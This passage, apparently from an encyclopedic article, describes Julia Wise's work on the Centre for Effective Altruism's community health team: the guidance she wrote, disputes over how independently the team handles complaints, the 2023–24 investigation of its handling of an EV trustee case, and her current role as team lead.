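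By 2022 the team also included Chana Messinger, who became interim head that November when Ross stepped back to deal with the FTX crisis as a member of EV's US board. The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2023 update, *Community Health & Special Projects*, describes Low as the main person handling cases, with Darnell about to join her from the events team. Wise was by then spending more time on a project about reforming EA organisations. According to the update, the team's longer name, Community Health and Special Projects, reflected its work on matters such as risky new projects and programmes for minors. Ross was managing the team again when Wise, Low and Darnell published their new contact post on 6 September 2024.

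In the one other count CEA has published, the team handled 19 cases of harm between people in the movement over twelve months, mostly in 2021. The 63 concerns in 2019 included many other kinds of request, and Wise's figure of 135 covers only situations involving confidentiality, so the three figures can't show whether problems became more common as the movement grew.

### Advice that came out of the cases

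The liaison job description included turning recurring problems into guidance, and Wise did a lot of this. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our writing & resources* lists 33 pieces published between 2017 and 2025, and Wise wrote or co-wrote 17 of them.

Wise (2016), in *Making EA groups more welcoming*, warned that a group founded by a few similar people tends to recruit more people like them, even if nobody intends it. Much of her advice was about small practical barriers. The Boston group had found that its older members mostly lived in the suburbs and drove, while younger ones lived in the city and used public transport, so she suggested varying where groups met. Name tags would keep people from being mistaken for others who looked a bit like them. Organisers could explain jargon as it came up, and rotate jobs such as taking minutes and bringing snacks so that these didn't fall to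 people by gender. If someone complained about another member, the organiser should ask that person before telling anyone else, even other organisers. One commenter worried that a long list of extra steps might discourage volunteers from organising anything.

Wise's advice for job seekers draws most clearly on individual cases. *Things to check about a job or internship* (Wise, 2024) was based on several situations she had heard about inside and outside the movement, and on her own first internship, which paid $200 a month plus room and board. A dental checkup had cost her most of a month's income. She advised people to check whether they could afford a flight home if they had to leave suddenly, and what would happen if they got a concussion and needed a month's rest. She suggested that anyone living at their workplace find out whether they would have their own room and could get away from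 their colleagues, and that anyone working abroad make sure they weren't expected to do it on a tourist visa.

Wise also told readers to get the terms in writing. If an employer had only discussed them in conversation, the new employee could send a message listing what they had agreed and asking whether it was right. She suggested talking to someone who had left the organisation. Most of this is sensible in any industry, but it matters more in a movement where people often join small, informal projects because they believe in them. One person she consulted had loved working on such projects and warned against assuming that a larger organisation was always better.

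Her advice to people who already had a job was sometimes blunter. *Advice to a new EA org employee* (Wise, 2022) describes what she told a friend starting at an organisation that worked on threats to humanity's survival, where staff expected very powerful AI soon. She said the organisation was "not trying to guard you against burnout", so the friend would have to decide how much protection to arrange. She also advised the friend to think about how far to mix work with housing, dating and friendship, since many people there mixed them.

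Wise and her colleagues had often heard that effective altruism was unusually bad for people's mental health. In *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, Wise, Low and Darnell (2025) answered with a 2022 survey in which most respondents said their involvement had a neutral or positive effect. They pointed out that people who had left because of bad experiences were probably missing from the survey, and that nobody had compared people in the movement with similar people outside it. The evidence therefore suggests that most of those who stay don't feel harmed, but it can't show that effective altruism improved their mental health. The liaisons had also talked to people for whom involvement had clearly been bad. They told readers who were struggling that they could ask for support, change roles or step back, even if others around them were thriving.

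In April 2026 the team returned to the subject of Wise's 2016 guide in *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture* (Wise, Darnell and Low, 2026), which collected material on codes of conduct, inclusion and how a group might appoint its own contact person. The team offered to talk through specific problems and said organisers could ask how it would handle a situation before giving any details. Asking first was worth doing if the problem involved a CEA employee, because the liaisons would have to inform CEA's legal team and might have to hand the matter over to HR.

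## Disputes over complaint handling, reform proposals and her present role

The main objection to Wise's job is that she works for CEA, which people may need to complain about. For example, the liaisons must tell CEA's lawyers about problems with CEA staff.

### The independence objection

CEA, one of the movement's central organisations, pays the liaisons. Some complaints they receive will concern the movement's leaders, its funders or CEA's own staff. A liaison may have reasons to go easy on these people, who could be her friends, sit on a board above her, or decide whether her employer gets its next grant. Even if she is fair, the person complaining can't tell. Some people will therefore keep serious complaints to themselves, and the liaisons will miss repeated problems with one person that a central contact is supposed to notice.

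CEA employs the liaisons, and its stake in the movement has grown. In its review of 2025, CEA listed growing the movement and improving its reputation among its main goals. It also became a grantmaker in July 2025, when it merged with EA Funds, which Low advises, according to CEA's *Meet the team*.

The community health team has also helped to manage bad publicity. According to CEA's *Mistakes we've made*, a list last updated in January 2024, the team led a network that responded to media coverage of the movement and looked out for risks. A harassment complaint against a prominent person could become a news story, so the same few people might have to help the complainant while worrying about press coverage. CEA hired a head of communications in 2022 and now has separate staff to deal with journalists, which should ease this conflict.

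A complaint about a leader or funder could easily involve someone close to the team, because the movement's institutions share so many people. Ross headed the team while sitting on the board of EV US. In early 2024, Effective Ventures announced that she would leave the board and introduced a new trustee who was a director at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Zachary Robinson, who became CEA's chief executive that February, had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff.

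One commenter on the EA Forum worried that if the team treated the apparent value of someone's work as a reason for leniency, it might do too little about people who seemed important. The commenter wasn't sure that the team did this.

None of these ties proves that a liaison has been biased, since people can act fairly against their employer's interests. An outsider would also need CEA's cooperation to keep anyone out of its conferences. But the objection doesn't depend on actual bias. Reasonable doubt about a liaison's fairness is enough to keep a complainant away, and in 2023 people had new grounds for doubt.

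### The TIME article and the boards' findings

*Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), an article in TIME, reported that seven women connected to the movement said they had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within it. One man the article described but didn't name was a trustee of EV UK, one of the two Effective Ventures charities behind CEA. He resigned eight days after the article appeared. Wise had heard concerns about his behaviour towards women and had spoken to him and some of his colleagues in 2021. CEA has since acknowledged that these steps weren't adequate.

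The two charities hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate his conduct and the team's response. On 29 January 2024, the boards of EV US and EV UK published their conclusions. The boards believed the team had handled some of the reports about him reasonably, but not others.

Wise was a friend of the trustee. The boards had no clear evidence that this had unduly biased her response, but the possible appearance of bias undermined the credibility of her investigation. The team had no formal way to pass such a case to someone else and no clear policy on when to take a complaint to the boards. Wise alerted the full boards only after the TIME article. She had earlier told two board members some of what she knew, but she had approached one in their role as staff at a research institute and the other, Ross, as a colleague.

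There were also few checks on Wise's decisions. Ross had only partial information, and the rest of the team knew nothing of the concerns until the article came out. The boards thought the team should have tried harder to get more information from at least one of the women, given the trustee's standing and the possibility of a pattern.

The boards considered firing or suspending members of the team. They decided against both because they thought the mistakes were unintentional and their effects not serious enough to justify either step, though they believed the mistakes had done harm.

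The trustee helped oversee the charity Wise worked for, so this was the kind of case the objection describes. Yet there is little sign that she was lenient with him to protect her job. She told him his behaviour was inappropriate, and some of the incidents happened after that warning. In her apology, she wrote that she hadn't properly thought through his role on the board. She seems to have overlooked the conflict of interest, and a formal rule might have prevented that.

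A friend can also investigate poorly without wanting to protect anyone. In the comments on the findings, one reader argued that you can learn little about how someone treats people with less power from a colleague's good impression of him. Another replied that it was still some evidence. Even if it is, an investigator who starts with a good impression needs to hear from people who had a different experience, and the boards found the team's follow-up lacking in this respect.

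The boards were ruling on a former trustee and on staff of a project they governed, so they were not outside judges, though Ross took no part. Only the boards and their legal teams read the full report. They withheld much of the evidence to protect the people interviewed, and advised readers to change their minds less than they would with all the details.

### How far the replies meet the objection

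Wise apologised in a comment on the boards' post. She wished she had asked the women whether she could get a second opinion or hand the case to a colleague. She said that when the trustee told her he believed he had made a woman uncomfortable, she should have tried to get the woman's side of the story, which would have given her a clearer picture of what he had done. She also wished she had been more specific about what he needed to change and had raised her concerns with CEA and EV earlier.

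The boards told the team to write formal policies on conflicts of interest and on escalating complaints, and required the general counsels of both charities to approve them. The team had been reviewing its own rules since early 2023. CEA said the wider problem arose because the team's policies and structure had not kept up as the team and the movement grew.

One reader thought the changes were good but doubted that fixing the errors in one case would prevent different ones, and asked what could have helped the team notice the problem before such a damaging failure. Wise answered that, as the team gained caseworkers, it had helped to check important cases with colleagues and managers. This is a reasonable response to the oversight she described, since a colleague may see that a friendship or a board seat matters when the person handling the case does not, although colleagues at CEA still share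 an employer.

Under the recusal rules that liaisons now follow, Wise would probably have handed the 2021 case to someone else. But when a complaint concerns a senior person or a major funder, the rules still let CEA decide whether it needs outside help and whom to ask.

Approval by EV's lawyers was one check from outside CEA's management, but a temporary one. The boards warned that their decisions would bind EV's projects only while those projects remained part of EV, and CEA later planned to become independent in the first half of 2026.

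The replies are least convincing when the complaint is about CEA itself. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, a former employee describes contacting the community health team about a colleague's conduct. As the former employee understands it, the team tried to step in, but CEA said the team should not get involved in an HR issue. Robinson has apologised for CEA's handling of the case and acknowledged that CEA should have investigated sooner, but he doesn't discuss the liaisons' role in his apology.

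If the author's understanding is right, the liaisons were willing to help and their employer stopped them. An employer has reasons to keep such cases with HR, including duties of confidentiality to the staff involved. But Robinson himself thought CEA had been "too focused on following a standard HR process". So the liaisons may not be much of an alternative to management for CEA's own staff.

### Two broken confidences

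CEA's list of mistakes also includes the two occasions, in 2018 and 2021, when Wise accidentally broke confidentiality.

In the 2018 case, a critic asked to send Wise a draft critique of a book by MacAskill in confidence, and she agreed. The critic sent further versions the following week. When Wise saw that the draft was 18 pages of technical material, she realised she wasn't the right person to review it and forwarded it to someone on MacAskill's team. She had forgotten that the first email asked her not to share it, and she didn't check.

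Wise called this careless and apologised. She thought she had seen the exchange as document review, and would have been more alert to a request about someone's personal life. One reader accepted this and said that people shouldn't expect her to review books in confidence anyway. Another thought an apology in a comment thread was not enough and that such a serious mistake belonged on CEA's public list. Wise added it there and to her own post about being a contact person, and said she had become much more careful. CEA has acknowledged that her post should have included the information earlier.

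This mistake bears on her independence because she was the movement's contact person and sent a confidential draft criticising one of its founders to that founder's staff. Wise's explanation is plausible, but the critic could not have known whether it was an accident or favouritism.

### Proposals for reform

On 9 November 2023, Wise published four posts about reforming EA organisations, on problems much like those in her own team's case.

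*COI policies for grantmakers* covers conflicts of interest among people who award grants. Funders and applicants in the movement often know each other, so a grantmaker may have to judge a friend's project. A policy can set out in advance who should step aside. *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* is for people who need to escalate a problem. Choosing where to report it can be difficult if the person in charge is the problem, or if someone might lose their job over a complaint.

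For *Takes from staff at orgs with leadership that went off the rails*, Wise consulted people with experience of organisations whose leaders had gone wrong, and staff often notice problems before a board does. *Further possible projects on EA reform*, the longest of the four, describes work that people could still take up.

Less than three months later, the EV boards criticised Wise's own team for lacking clear policies on conflicts of interest and escalation. She was therefore writing about both subjects while the team was still revising its rules on them. This makes her an awkward person to raise them, though she had recent experience of what can happen without such rules.

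The post on staff experiences received 134 points from EA Forum readers and the whistleblowing resource only 25. These votes are a poor guide to usefulness, since a whistleblowing guide may matter a great deal to the few people who need it, and they don't show whether any organisation changed its policies. The changes easiest to trace in this period came from the EV boards, which ordered new rules for the team and began checking with it before appointing trustees. These checks gave the liaisons a way to pass information to the boards that they had lacked in 2021.

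On 4 March 2025 Wise published *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA*, which drew 24 comments. She had been involved in such efforts since at least her 2016 guide for local groups.

In comments on the Forum, Wise has also advised student organisers to make clear that members of a group disagree. If some think students should explore their career options as usual and others think they should drop out to work urgently on AI safety, newcomers should hear that the group includes both views. Organisers who always serve vegan food should explain that it suits the mix of people in the group, because newcomers may otherwise assume that everyone in the movement has to be vegan. Only about half the people in the movement's survey are vegetarian or vegan.

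### Community Health Lead

Ross was still managing the team in September 2024. Wise has since become its head, and in late November 2026 CEA listed her as Community Health Lead, with four colleagues on the team. Low and Darnell remain community liaisons. A third liaison, Jonathan Mannhart, previously built the community health system at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps. Marta Strzyga coordinates projects, works on internal systems and analyses the team's work.

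Wise is still a contact person. CEA says she has particular experience with organisational health and policies, mental health, serious harm between people, and serving as the contact person at multi-day events.

The team now has more people who can take over a case or give a second opinion. But one of the boards' criticisms is harder to answer now that Wise leads the team. In 2021, part of the problem was that Ross knew too little to check her decisions. Now the liaisons who review her cases report to her, and only CEA's leadership can check her decisions from above.

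Wise can advise other organisations on whom to hire, but she can't overrule them. In autumn 2026, someone defending an announcement on the Forum mentioned having sent the community health team a draft. Wise replied that the email had reached her about 16 hours before the announcement went up. Since the writer had brought up her team, she gave her opinion: "don't hire someone with a fraud conviction for a finance or philanthropy role." She didn't name the organisation or the person. Robinson has similarly said that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA.

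In another comment, Wise thanked the sender for the advance notice, which she said had been optional. But she found it odd to mention the notice publicly, because telling her "doesn't really make a difference on the overall situation".
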